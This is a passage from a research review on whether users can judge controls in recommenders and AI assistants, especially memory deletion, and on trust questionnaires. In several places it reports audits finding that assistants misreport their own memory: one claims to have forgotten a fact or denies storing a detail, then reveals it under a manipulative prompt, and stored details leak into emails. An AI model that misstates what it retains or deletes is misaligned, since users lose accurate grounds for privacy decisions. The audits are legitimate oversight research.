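The low correlation also makes it unclear what the scale measures. A person may feel in control because the slider responds, and still agree that forces beyond their control decided which posts were available. Hsu and colleagues suggest that people who left the slider alone may have taken "in control" to mean that they could change the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they had changed the feed. The follow-up experiments fit this idea, since people who had a slider but didn't use it tended to feel more in control than people without one, but weren't more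 satisfied. A question about what people could do may get the same answer for a working slider and a fake one, because people can move either.

The experiment therefore can't establish that people are unable to tell the two sliders apart. It does show that an evaluator could not have identified the working slider from several hundred people's answers on this control scale. A better scale might make that possible, and the obvious improvement is to ask people directly whether the slider had sorted the posts by popularity. The study's main measures did not include that question.

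The task also gave people little reason to notice that the slider was a placebo. They had one minute, no goal and no particular need for popular posts. Each post displayed its number of likes, so they could have checked whether the slider worked. Someone looking for the day's most popular news story might have noticed quickly.

People who believe in a fake control may act on that belief, even if the control adds little to their satisfaction. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook setting that appeared to restrict data to "Friends Only" while Facebook still shared the data with third-party apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a five-billion-dollar settlement followed. They also cite research in which people with finer control over how their information was shared chose to share more of it. If the same applies to assistants, a user who wrongly trusts a delete button may tell the assistant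 things they would otherwise have kept private.

### How much influence people ask for

People in the slider experiments didn't know how much influence they had. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told participants exactly how much they had. Participants predicted high school students' percentile scores on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

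In the first study, with 288 people, 32 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it, and when they could overrule any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73 percent did.

The second study varied the size of the permitted adjustment among 816 people.

| Largest permitted adjustment | Chose the model (%) | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
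|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68 | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71 | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71 | 5.0 |

Reducing people's influence by four fifths had no detectable effect on their choice. On average, they used only about half or two thirds of the adjustment they were allowed. In a third study, with 818 people, those who could adjust the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were as satisfied with the process as those who could change them freely. Both groups were more satisfied than people who could not change the forecasts.

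The people who could make small adjustments used the model more often, made more accurate forecasts and earned larger bonuses, so a little control gave them a good reason to accept useful help and did not fool them. But the results also suggest that satisfaction and adoption may be poor measures for comparing controls. If an instruction shifts one assistant's answers by 5 percentage points and another's by 65, users may be about equally willing to use both assistants, as long as each gives them some say.

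The warning applies less clearly to perceived control. Dietvorst and colleagues report people's satisfaction and confidence, not how much control they felt they had. People who knew they could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles might well have reported less control than those who could move it by 10. The researchers also didn't test adjustments smaller than 2 percentiles, which people may have considered pointless.

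*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the basic comparison with 180 people and also tested whether showing how the model worked made people more likely to choose it. When people could adjust the predictions, 73.9 percent chose the model, compared with 51.1 percent when they couldn't. The explanation made no significant difference (63.9 percent chose the model with it and 60.2 percent without it). The researchers had expected it to help most when people couldn't adjust the predictions. In TasteWeights, a graph explaining the recommendations had made people feel more in control, but that is a different outcome from agreeing to rely on a system.

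### What a description of AI adds

Companies tell people what a control does before they use it, and that description alone can change the ratings. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people word puzzles. They told some participants that an AI read their faces through a webcam and chose puzzles of suitable difficulty, others that an AI adjusted the difficulty after each mistake, and the rest that they would get no help. There was no AI, and the difficulty was the same for everyone.

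In the first experiment, both descriptions raised expectations among the 369 participants. In the second, 100 people tried the puzzles with and without the supposed webcam AI, and rated their own performance higher with it. Error rates did not differ significantly in either experiment. People who expected to do well tended to solve more puzzles, but this may be because they already knew they were good at them.

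The announcement of an assistant's new memory page works like these descriptions. If users rate the new page higher than the old one, some of the difference may come from what the company told them about it. Medical researchers deal with this by giving the comparison group a sham treatment. An evaluator of assistants could likewise give a second group the same description and a page that doesn't work, and tell everyone afterwards. Kosch and colleagues searched a large library of computing research and found only four studies with this kind of placebo comparison.

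Knowing more about how an assistant works doesn't necessarily help people notice its faults. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant, and planted spelling and grammar errors in some of its suggestions. One group watched a video on how to use the assistant, while the other group's video also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. They also tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, perhaps because understanding the assistant made them trust it too much. The study is small and looked at suggestions rather than settings, but its errors were much easier to spot than an assistant's failure to delete a memory.

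People look for evidence that a control has worked. In the interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, some of the 19 participants said they felt empowered when their actions produced immediate, noticeable changes. Hidden mechanisms and inconsistent results frustrated others, and one said that understanding the algorithm's logic hadn't made them feel in control. To show people the effects of their changes, the researchers' prototype marked each recommendation with a coloured icon for the kind of data that had contributed most to it. Someone who gave more weight to their clicks and likes should have seen more of the green icons for that data in their feed.

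This should help people detect a control that does nothing, but it wouldn't expose Hsu and colleagues' placebo slider, which also produced an immediate and noticeable change. The prototype was a clickable mock-up with simulated posts, so its high scores for control reflect what people expected such settings to do. To check a control, users need to see whether it made the change they asked for, and an icon helps only if it is accurate.

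### Feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

People who have used a control for years might judge it more accurately than people who have used it for a minute. YouTube is the best place to check this, because researchers have both measured what its feedback buttons do and asked users what they think of the buttons.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, ran 139 automated accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics, and then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. They compared the topic's share of homepage recommendations before and after these actions. They also surveyed 300 American adults, and those who had used a button against unwanted videos rated how well it worked.

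*Does This Button Work?*, a study by Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, used data that 22,722 volunteers shared about their use of YouTube. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Pressing it triggered one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random. Engadget reported how many unwanted recommendations each button prevented.

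| Button | Topic removed from homepage, automated accounts (%) | Unwanted recommendations prevented, volunteers (%) | Users' rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 49 | 43 | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 77 | 29 | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 88 | 11 | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 30–45 | 12 | 2.52 |

"Not interested" removed the most unwanted videos in the test with automated accounts, but users rated two other buttons as more effective. Liu and colleagues conclude that users' perceptions of these buttons contradicted the audit. But users' ratings agree fairly well with Mozilla's results, which also put "Don't recommend channel" first and removal from the watch history second. With only four buttons, the agreement could be a coincidence.

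The results differ so much partly because the two audits measured different things. The automated accounts repeatedly pressed one button for a single topic and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever they disliked and otherwise used the site as usual, sometimes watching videos similar to those they had just rejected. An ordinary user's experience is probably closer to the volunteers', so a low rating for "Not interested" may accurately reflect what the button does for someone who presses it occasionally.

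People can also check whether "Don't recommend channel" works. In the automated accounts, at most 2 percent of the remaining homepage recommendations came from channels the account had blocked, although other channels on the same topic still appeared. A user who wants one channel gone will see it disappear and can reasonably rate the button highly, but one who wants the whole topic gone will be disappointed.

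None of the buttons significantly reduced recommendations on the pages where people watch videos. Someone could use a button to remove a topic from the homepage, see it recommended beside the next video and conclude that the button didn't work. Many people never try "Not interested", since 44 percent of those surveyed hadn't known it existed.

Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 of its participants. People felt that YouTube's controls did not change their recommendations at all. Mozilla concluded that the controls had a small effect, preventing between 11 and 43 percent of unwanted recommendations, so people were roughly right but somewhat too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a study of YouTube's failings may also be more dissatisfied than most.

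On TikTok, people may underestimate a control that works well. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit with copied accounts, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts that had never shown interest in cooking.

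Over 200 videos, a person who used the button would still see nine or ten about cooking. They might well conclude that TikTok was ignoring them, since they can't see the 61 they would otherwise have been shown. The effect also doesn't always last. When accounts stopped using the button and watched videos on the topic again, the topic returned in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped the videos.

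Audits are not a fixed standard for judging users' beliefs either. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier work three years later and found significantly different results. Small changes in how the automated accounts behaved also affected the results, and in some set-ups TikTok may not have counted explicit actions at all. If an audit finds no effect, its automated accounts may not have imitated a person well enough. A user's belief can also be out of date because the platform has changed since they last tested the button.

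### Conversations and delayed effects

Hsu and colleagues' sliders rearranged the feed as soon as people moved them. Many of an assistant's controls take effect later, in a conversation on another subject. Hsu and colleagues list delayed effects as a gap in their evidence. A button such as "See less like this" changes a feed for an unknown time with no immediate visible result, and a setting that deletes personal data may never produce one.

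People can easily miss it when a control stops working some time after they set it. *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research on Facebook users who had chosen to see posts in chronological order and didn't notice when Facebook later switched them back to its own ranking. In the paper's own survey of 75 people, about half did no better than chance at saying which Facebook settings existed, so they probably wouldn't know which ones were still working.

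Assistants make this harder because people rarely ask the same thing twice, and an assistant can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant mentions a user's old job in one of every five answers where it could come up. The user deletes the memory, but the delete button does nothing. The chance that the next five such answers leave out the job anyway is:

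0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

About one user in three would see five clean answers in a row and might conclude that the deletion had worked. A user would need 14 clean answers in a row before the chance of getting them by luck fell below 5 percent, and for many users that could take weeks of conversation.

Users can also think a working control is broken. Someone may delete their job from an assistant's memory, and the deletion may work as described while a copy remains in an old chat or a connected app. When the assistant mentions the job again, the user decides that the delete button does nothing. The effect may also be delayed, as when Gemini takes days to reflect a deleted email. Users asked about control on the day of the edit would then be reporting what they expect, and a month later they would be relying on their memory of a few answers.

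An assistant asked to forget something can also say that it has, whether or not it has deleted anything. The user gets an immediate and noticeable response either way, as people did from the placebo slider.

In other ways a conversation is easier to check than a feed. A user who asks for replies in Spanish will notice at once if the next one is in English, and can repeat the request to see whether it was an accident. Users can also check instructions about length or tone if the change is large enough to notice. Their reports should therefore be most informative about instructions that visibly change every answer, and least informative about deletions, where success means that something never comes up again.

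## What editing or deleting an assistant's memory changes

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a week of dinners and mentions that they have ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. ChatGPT may store this fact as a memory, include it in a summary of the user, retrieve it months later and use it in an answer about travel insurance. By then the fact exists in several places, and deleting it from one doesn't necessarily remove it from the others.

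| Step in ChatGPT | What the user can see | What the user can do | How the edit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said | The chat | Delete the chat | A memory made from it remains |
| Extracted | Sometimes a notice | Use a temporary chat or turn memory off | The user doesn't know that anything was saved |
| Stored | A list, in the legacy system | Delete an entry | The chat still contains the fact |
| Summarised | The memory summary | Correct a passage | The summary leaves things out |
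| Retrieved | Sometimes a list of sources | Mark a source as not relevant | The list may be incomplete |
| Used | The answer | Object to it | The answer becomes part of another chat |

### Who writes the memories

Users seem to have requested few of ChatGPT's original saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had obtained copies of it under European privacy law. The files show each time ChatGPT wrote a memory and the user's message just before it. Only 84 of the 2,050 entries (4 percent) followed a detected request.

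Dash and colleagues detected requests by searching the messages for phrases such as "remember", "add to memory" and "forget". That search would miss a request such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the other 96 percent probably includes some memories that users did ask for. But the search would have had to miss 941 of 1,025 requests for users to have asked for even half of the entries.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same in a larger collection. Direct commands accounted for 4.64 percent of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users. To identify commands, Zaman and Hoque searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and accepted phrases at least 80 percent similar to catch typing errors and variant spellings. A looser threshold had wrongly flagged questions such as "do you remember the news?" as commands.

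The two datasets almost certainly don't overlap. Dash and colleagues recruited participants through the site Prolific, while Zaman and Hoque used another site, Clickworker, to recruit people living in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The second result is therefore a real replication, although both studies relied on keywords and would tend to miss the same kinds of request.

Both studies counted entries that ChatGPT wrote with its saved-memory tool. In June 2026, OpenAI began to introduce a system that composes memories in the background. Zaman and Hoque's data end in February 2026, and Dash and colleagues' data probably also predate the system. Users may initiate an even smaller share of memories under the new system, but neither study can confirm this.

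People may be glad that an assistant saved a memory they never requested, but they have less reason to look for it. ChatGPT can show a "memory updated" notice, but it did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried this themselves.

Most of these memories seem to be accurate. Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure is weaker than it sounds because it measures how many of a memory's words also appear in the user's history, and a long history contains most ordinary words. The history also included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47 percent.

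The better evidence comes from a language model that judged whether each memory followed from the history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as reasonable inferences, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is a fair guess, but someone who asked the same thing while buying a present for a friend would have to find the entry to correct it.

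Text that a user pastes in can also create memories. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. They set up accounts for two invented people and revealed 83 kinds of personal detail, such as illnesses and job promotions, during ordinary tasks. On other accounts, they pasted in emails and documents containing the details and phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65.1 percent of the details from pasted text and 39.8 percent from ordinary chats. For Claude, the figures were 47.0 and 31.3 percent. Someone who only wanted an email summarised could therefore end up with a lasting record of what it said.

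### How one fact becomes several

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes typical memory software for AI agents. When a message arrives, the software finds related memories and shows them to a language model, which then writes new ones, so a new summary can pick up a detail from an older one. In one run, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. If the user deletes a message, the memories that a model wrote from it remain. Storage can also add copies. For example, one version of mem0, a memory tool for developers, saves the text of a deleted memory in a history table.

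The assistant's own replies are copies too. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives the example of a user who says that they live in Paris. Even if the user deletes that message and the reply confirming it, later replies still contain enough to work out the city. Ohrimenko therefore defines everything that depends on a message m as follows:

Dep(m) = m, plus every reply the model wrote with m, or anything else in Dep(m), in its input

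To delete m fully, the system has to remove all of Dep(m), which can be very destructive. If the model rereads the whole conversation before each reply, every reply after m depends on it, including those about unrelated subjects. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the damage by giving the model only the most relevant earlier messages and recording which ones it used.

Ohrimenko also shows deletions failing in three products. After being asked to forget a fact, ChatGPT mentioned it again in the next interaction. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but later referred to it because the original chat still existed. In Gemini, deleting individual prompts left behind replies that contained the same information. The companies acknowledged the reports. These are single examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

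An assistant that can correct a fact may still fail to delete it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether memory systems remove information when a user asks in ordinary language. One of them, A-MEM, can overwrite a note but can't delete one. It nearly always replaced a fact when users asked, but it kept most of the facts they asked it to delete. An evaluator who saw a user change their home town from Leeds to York shouldn't assume that the user could also make the assistant forget where they live.

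### Deleting a message but not its summary

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, October 2026) tested deletion with a matched comparison. The researchers wrote 200 profiles, each with an invented secret code. In one version, the agent received a message containing the code and built its memory, and then the message was deleted. In the other, it received a neutral message without the code. The researchers then asked the agent for the code in both versions. Any difference in how often it gave the code must come from the deleted message.

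The study compared two kinds of memory. Flat memory is a set of separate messages, so deleting the message with the code removes the code. Hierarchical memory also contains a summary that the system made before the deletion, and deleting the message doesn't change the summary.

With hierarchical memory, the researchers recovered the code from 136 of the 200 profiles by asking one direct question, a rate of 68.0 percent (95 percent interval 61.5 to 74.5). Agents that had never received the code never gave it. With flat memory, the researchers recovered no codes.

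Every profile still contained the code, or the parts needed to build it, so the rate of 0.680 doesn't mean that a third of the deletions worked. The "summary" was the text of all the messages joined together, and the model could read all of it. The model recovered 136 of the 150 codes that had appeared whole in a message, and none of the 50 whose parts had been spread across several messages.

This constructed test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it can't show how often ChatGPT, which writes real summaries, keeps a deleted fact. But it shows why the structure of the memory matters. To delete a message from a flat store, the system only has to find it, while in a hierarchical store it also has to identify which summaries drew on it. When Saleh and colleagues kept a complete record of these links and rebuilt the affected summaries without the deleted message, they recovered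 no codes. A commercial system may not have a complete record. There are also more than these two designs, and *MemCut* (2026) compares five, from stores that keep every message word for word to one that keeps summaries without the original text.

In another experiment, memory contained the three parts of the code and the rule for joining them, but not the complete code. Qwen and two other small models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When one part was missing, they never rebuilt it, but they usually still revealed the other two parts. Similarly, if a user deletes every memory that names an illness but leaves one about a weekly appointment at a specialist clinic, an assistant could still infer the illness.

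Saleh and colleagues also found a scoring error that could mislead other evaluators. In one set of tests, two of the models appeared to recover nothing because the scoring program was set up for a different answer format from the one the models had been told to use. But 77 of one model's 104 replies and 78 of the other's contained the secret. A company testing deletion hopes for a score of zero, so a similar error would make a deletion feature that doesn't work appear to work perfectly.

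### When an assistant stops mentioning something

An assistant may stop repeating a fact but still store it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, July 2026) tests for this difference in the numbers that a model computes from a conversation and uses to write a reply, not in a list of written memories. Ramesh modified Google's open model Gemma 3 to track which stored numbers came from which exchange. To delete an exchange, the system excludes its numbers and recalculates how much weight to give the rest.

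In one of Ramesh's examples, a user describes three bicycles to an assistant and later mentions buying a fourth. The user asks the assistant to forget the fourth but keep everything else, including a tourist office's phone number. If the assistant then says it doesn't know about a fourth bicycle, it may have lost the information or may only be withholding it.

Ramesh therefore recalculates the remaining memory independently to check whether the system made the intended edit. Ramesh also compares the edited memory with one built from the same conversation without the deleted exchange. This second check is more demanding because the fourth bicycle may have affected the numbers the model computed for later messages.

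The edits passed the first check almost exactly. The edited model also revealed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget them. But an attack could still distinguish edited memories from memories that had never held the information, so some trace remained. The evidence comes from a few short invented records, and the method worked less well on smaller and larger versions of the model. Comparison with a memory that never held the information is still the right standard for an assistant that claims to have forgotten something, because a user who deletes a fact presumably wants the assistant to behave as if it had never known it.

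An assistant's own account of its memory is a poor test of what editing or deleting that memory has changed. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, Copilot denied storing a user's birth date when asked directly, then revealed it in response to a more manipulative prompt. Some of the systems in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* reported that information was unavailable when it was still stored. Even an accurate general answer may be incomplete. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, it listed 31.3 percent of the 83 details tested, but it revealed 71.1 percent when they asked about each one separately.

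Personal details can also affect an answer without appearing in it. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, had two models generate 800 websites from prompts that differed only in the user's name and age. Online shops made for women had fewer files and less JavaScript code than those made for men, and personal websites for older people were more likely to have photo galleries. In a separate study, 20 people built websites with their own ChatGPT accounts and noticed personalisation mainly in the content, and much less in the design or code. The experiment put the names and ages in the prompts, so it shows how models use such details but not whether the details remain after a user deletes them. Still, someone who deletes their age and checks only whether ChatGPT can state it could miss this kind of influence.

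Stored details can also reach other people by email, and deleting the memory afterwards doesn't recall an email that has already been sent. When Jarin and colleagues used prompts meant to draw stored details out of Gemini while it was sending emails, Gemini put one in an email to someone else in 31.9 percent of the tests.

### Five products after deletion

Jarin and colleagues' audit comes closest to showing what the delete buttons in real products do. They first deleted all the chats but left the assistant's memories in place, then asked about each detail. In a separate test, they also deleted the memories and waited 48 hours before asking. The table shows the percentage of answers that revealed the correct detail.

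| Assistant | Ordinary chats: memories kept | Ordinary chats: memories deleted | Pasted text: memories kept | Pasted text: memories deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

After the same deletions, Replika still revealed the detail in 13.4 percent of answers following ordinary chats and 17.8 percent following pasted text.

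Deletion removed most of what Claude and Gemini would reveal. After ordinary chats, it reduced the rate at which ChatGPT revealed information by only about a quarter, and what remained included health histories and drug use. Copilot's results are harder to explain, since the same deletion did almost nothing in one case and worked very well in the other. A delay or a fault in particular accounts could have caused this. With only two invented people, a problem with one account could greatly change a figure.

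The audit has no control accounts that never received the details, so it can't rule out lucky guesses as firmly as AfterDeleteBench can. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing unusual details, and Gemini's score of zero suggests that the answers were hard to guess. The 48-hour wait is a more serious limit, because OpenAI warns that deletions take time to have their full effect, so ChatGPT might have revealed less a month later. But a user who deletes a diagnosis may well assume that it is gone within two days.

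The audit also compared what the assistants' memory pages showed with what the assistants revealed when questioned. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT's page showed 39.8 percent of the details, but ChatGPT revealed 71.1 percent when asked about each one. Copilot's and Gemini's pages showed none, but the assistants revealed 34.9 and 30.1 percent, respectively. Gemini's new Memory summary was released months after the audit and may have narrowed the gap between what Gemini shows and what it reveals.

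Claude's page showed 25.3 percent of the details, and the one-by-one questions also revealed 25.3 percent. The match fits Anthropic's promise that users can see everything Claude remembers, but the published totals imply that Claude revealed about five details that weren't on its page. Even this small discrepancy matters because Anthropic promises a complete list. Claude may have inferred the five from details that were on the page, and the audit may have tested an earlier version of its memory.

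### What OpenAI says it leaves out and keeps

ChatGPT's memory summary may omit some details, including those that OpenAI's help page calls "unsuitable for the summary". The page doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive subjects are included, the summary could omit what a user most wants to find and delete.

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, but that the company may take up to 30 days to delete it permanently from its systems. OpenAI may keep the chat longer for legal or security reasons, or if it has already removed the link to the user's identity. In 2025, for example, a court order in its dispute with *The New York Times* required it to retain user data. Files that the user saved separately remain until the user deletes them.

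OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from them for deletion within 30 days, but the chats themselves stay. Turning memory off altogether doesn't delete the chats either, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns it back on. Someone who turned memory off to make ChatGPT forget a divorce could then see it learn about the divorce again.

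A company can keep a copy of a deleted memory without its assistant using it. A log that only engineers can read may not influence ChatGPT's answers, although it still matters for privacy. An outside test can detect a memory's influence on answers, but it can't show that the company has erased every copy. Outsiders need access to the company's systems to check that; otherwise they have to take its word.

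### Claims that remain untested from outside

Independent researchers have not yet tested several claims about these products. Jarin and colleagues did not repeat their questions after 30 days, so their audit can't show whether the details that ChatGPT still revealed eventually disappear. They also used free accounts, and paying users may have different memory systems.

Their test deleted everything at once, but most people probably want to remove one fact and keep the rest. It therefore didn't measure whether correcting a single passage in ChatGPT's summary changes later answers, or whether "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring up a subject less often. It also didn't cover the companies' promises about temporary and incognito chats.

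The published accuracy scores for the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026 come from OpenAI itself. The donation studies can't show how faithfully the new system represents users, because they examined the older saved memories.

The audit also can't show whether a deleted detail still affects answers that never mention it, because the researchers counted only answers that revealed the detail. To test this, evaluators could give two accounts the same history, except that on one they also tell the assistant the user's age and then delete it from memory. They could then ask the assistant to build the same website many times on each account and compare the code.

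## Whether control and trust can be told apart among assistant users

Separate scores for control and trust are useful only if people's answers distinguish between them. ResQue's scores for the two correlated weakly, at 0.261, but its respondents were rating websites, whereas an assistant talks to its users. If an assistant warmly confirms a request to forget a fact, that one sentence may make the user feel more in control, more trusting and more satisfied. Separate scores for control, trust and satisfaction may then all reflect the same good impression.

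### What has to stay the same

Before giving a recommender questionnaire to assistant users, researchers need evidence that it measures the same things among them as among recommender users. Statisticians call this property measurement invariance and test for it in steps.

They first check the factor structure, meaning which statements group together. If the statements about control and trust form two groups among recommender users but only one among assistant users, the transfer has failed. They then check whether each statement has the same loading in both groups. Without equal loadings, they can't compare the size of a path from control to trust, because a unit of control means something different in each group. Finally, they check the intercepts. An intercept is the answer that people at a fixed level of the construct give to a statement:

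answer = intercept + loading × level of the construct

Group averages can mislead when intercepts differ. In an invented example, users of a film site and users of an assistant rate three statements about control from 1 to 5. Each statement has a loading of 0.8, so an extra standard deviation of control adds 0.8 points to the answer. The average level of control is 0 for the film site's users and −0.25 for the assistant's users, who feel slightly less in control. But the assistant's users are more inclined to agree that changing things is easy, because they can type a request at any moment, whether or not it has any effect. That statement therefore has an intercept of 3.9 for them, while all the other intercepts are 3.0.

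| Statement | Film site, average answer | Assistant, average answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel in control of what the system knows about me." | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| "The system lets me change what it knows about me." | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| "I find it easy to change what the system knows about me." | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| All three | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The assistant gets the higher score even though its users feel less in control. Researchers who notice this can let that intercept differ between the groups and compare them on the other two statements, an approach called partial invariance. This works only if those two statements are sound.

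The same thing can happen within one product. If a company lets users correct what its assistant remembers about them by chatting instead of through a settings page, users' agreement that this is "easy" may rise sharply. The company could then report a gain in perceived control that its users don't feel.

### Trust questionnaires for AI

The closest evidence on invariance compares countries, not products. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a trust questionnaire for users in China and the United States. They gave 72 statements to 1,546 people, cut the list to 22, and tested those on another 1,426 people. The answers formed four factors:

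- affective trust, such as "AI is my close friend"
- competence trust, such as "The AI is reliable"
- benevolence and integrity, which includes being able to confide in the AI without it telling others
- perceived risk, such as "The AI is deceptive"

No two factors correlated above 0.67, and all four passed the researchers' test of discriminant validity. The benevolence and integrity factor, which comes closest to what people need from a memory control, is the weakest of the four. Its published average variance extracted is 0.589, but the squares of its printed loadings average 0.46, below the usual minimum of 0.5.

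The loadings were the same in both countries, but only some of the intercepts were. Anyone comparing the two countries' raw averages could therefore mistake a difference in how people answer for a difference in trust. All the respondents rated generative AI. A film site and an assistant arguably differ more than chatbots in two countries do, so evaluators shouldn't assume that their intercepts will match.

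De Duro, Veltri and Golino (2025), in *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, arrived at a much shorter scale, with six statements and two factors, cognitive and affective trust. The two-factor model fitted the answers very well (comparative fit index 0.995). People who had never used a language model reported less trust than people who had. That comparison also depends on equal intercepts across the two groups, and people who have never used a chatbot can only guess how reliable it is.

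Users do not always distinguish concepts that a questionnaire treats as separate. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used the eleven-statement Trust in AI Scale, which in theory covers competence, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, above the square roots of their average variance extracted (0.814 and 0.899), so the study merged them. The separate and merged models fitted about equally well, with comparative fit indices of 0.957 and 0.955 respectively, so a researcher who looked only at fit could have reported a distinction that people barely made.

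Trust seems to be distinct from some related constructs. In *User Intent to Use DeepSeek for Healthcare Purposes* (2025), a survey in several countries, trust passed the tests of discriminant validity against ease of use, usefulness, perceived risk and intention to use the model.

None of these questionnaires includes perceived control as a factor, so they can't show whether assistant users distinguish it from trust. The early version of CRS-Que covered both, but with only one statement each. A proper test would give assistant users several statements about each and check whether a model with two constructs fits the responses clearly better than a model with one. Given the result for benevolence and integrity, it should also report how strongly control and trust correlate.

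### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Even a sound trust scale measures only a belief. In their 2004 account of trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. They treat reliance as the behaviour that follows. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since a busy employee may rely on a tool despite distrusting it, and someone else may trust a tool but have no need for it.

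Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People misuse a system when they trust it too much and miss out on useful help when they trust it too little. Lee and See also use the term "resolution" for how finely people's trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones.

Users trust a delete button if they believe it works, and they might rely on it by telling the assistant about a diagnosis because they expect to be able to delete it. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT revealed deleted details from ordinary chats far more often than Claude did. If users of both rated their trust in deletion 4 out of 5, Claude's users would have much better grounds for that trust.

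An experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that trust can also differ from influence on the user. The researchers asked 801 people to imagine being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a quarrel. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although an AI had written all the replies.

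People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it. Flattering replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to apologise, and the AI label made no significant difference to these effects. A low trust score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will resist bad advice.

### Users who trust what they have shaped

Control and trust seem to go together for some people who customise their assistants. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (July 2026) asked 169 people in the United States and Britain open-ended questions. All had customised an AI in a lasting way, for example through custom instructions, and most used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product. About a quarter had customised theirs because they wanted an AI they could trust.

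Several users said they felt more confident in the AI's answers because they had set its tone, values, sources or boundaries. One said their customised system was over 90 percent accurate. Skjuve and colleagues did not measure how any of these systems behaved, and they suspect that customisation can inflate trust. They also warn of "pseudo-autonomy", in which people feel that they shape an AI while the provider still decides much of what it does.

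Some of this extra trust may be warranted. An assistant that follows an instruction to cite sources, or to admit when it doesn't know something, is easier to check. Following an instruction about tone gives users no such reason for confidence. The effort users put into customising an assistant may matter too, since Skjuve and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had customised an AI felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving when it failed. Such users might keep rating an assistant as trustworthy after it had ignored an instruction.

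Other participants did not fit this pattern. One made the AI colder to feel "a bit more in control", a reason that concerns control rather than accuracy. About a fifth wanted more pushback, and some of them found an AI more trustworthy when it disagreed. Another participant had tried to stop an assistant from agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". These accounts suggest that people can think about control and trust separately, but they can't show how strongly the two correlate.

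### One construct or two

Control and trust can be distinct even if feeling in control makes people trust an assistant more. But in a survey, a strong effect of control on trust can look the same as a general liking for the assistant, since either can make ratings of control and trust closely correlated.

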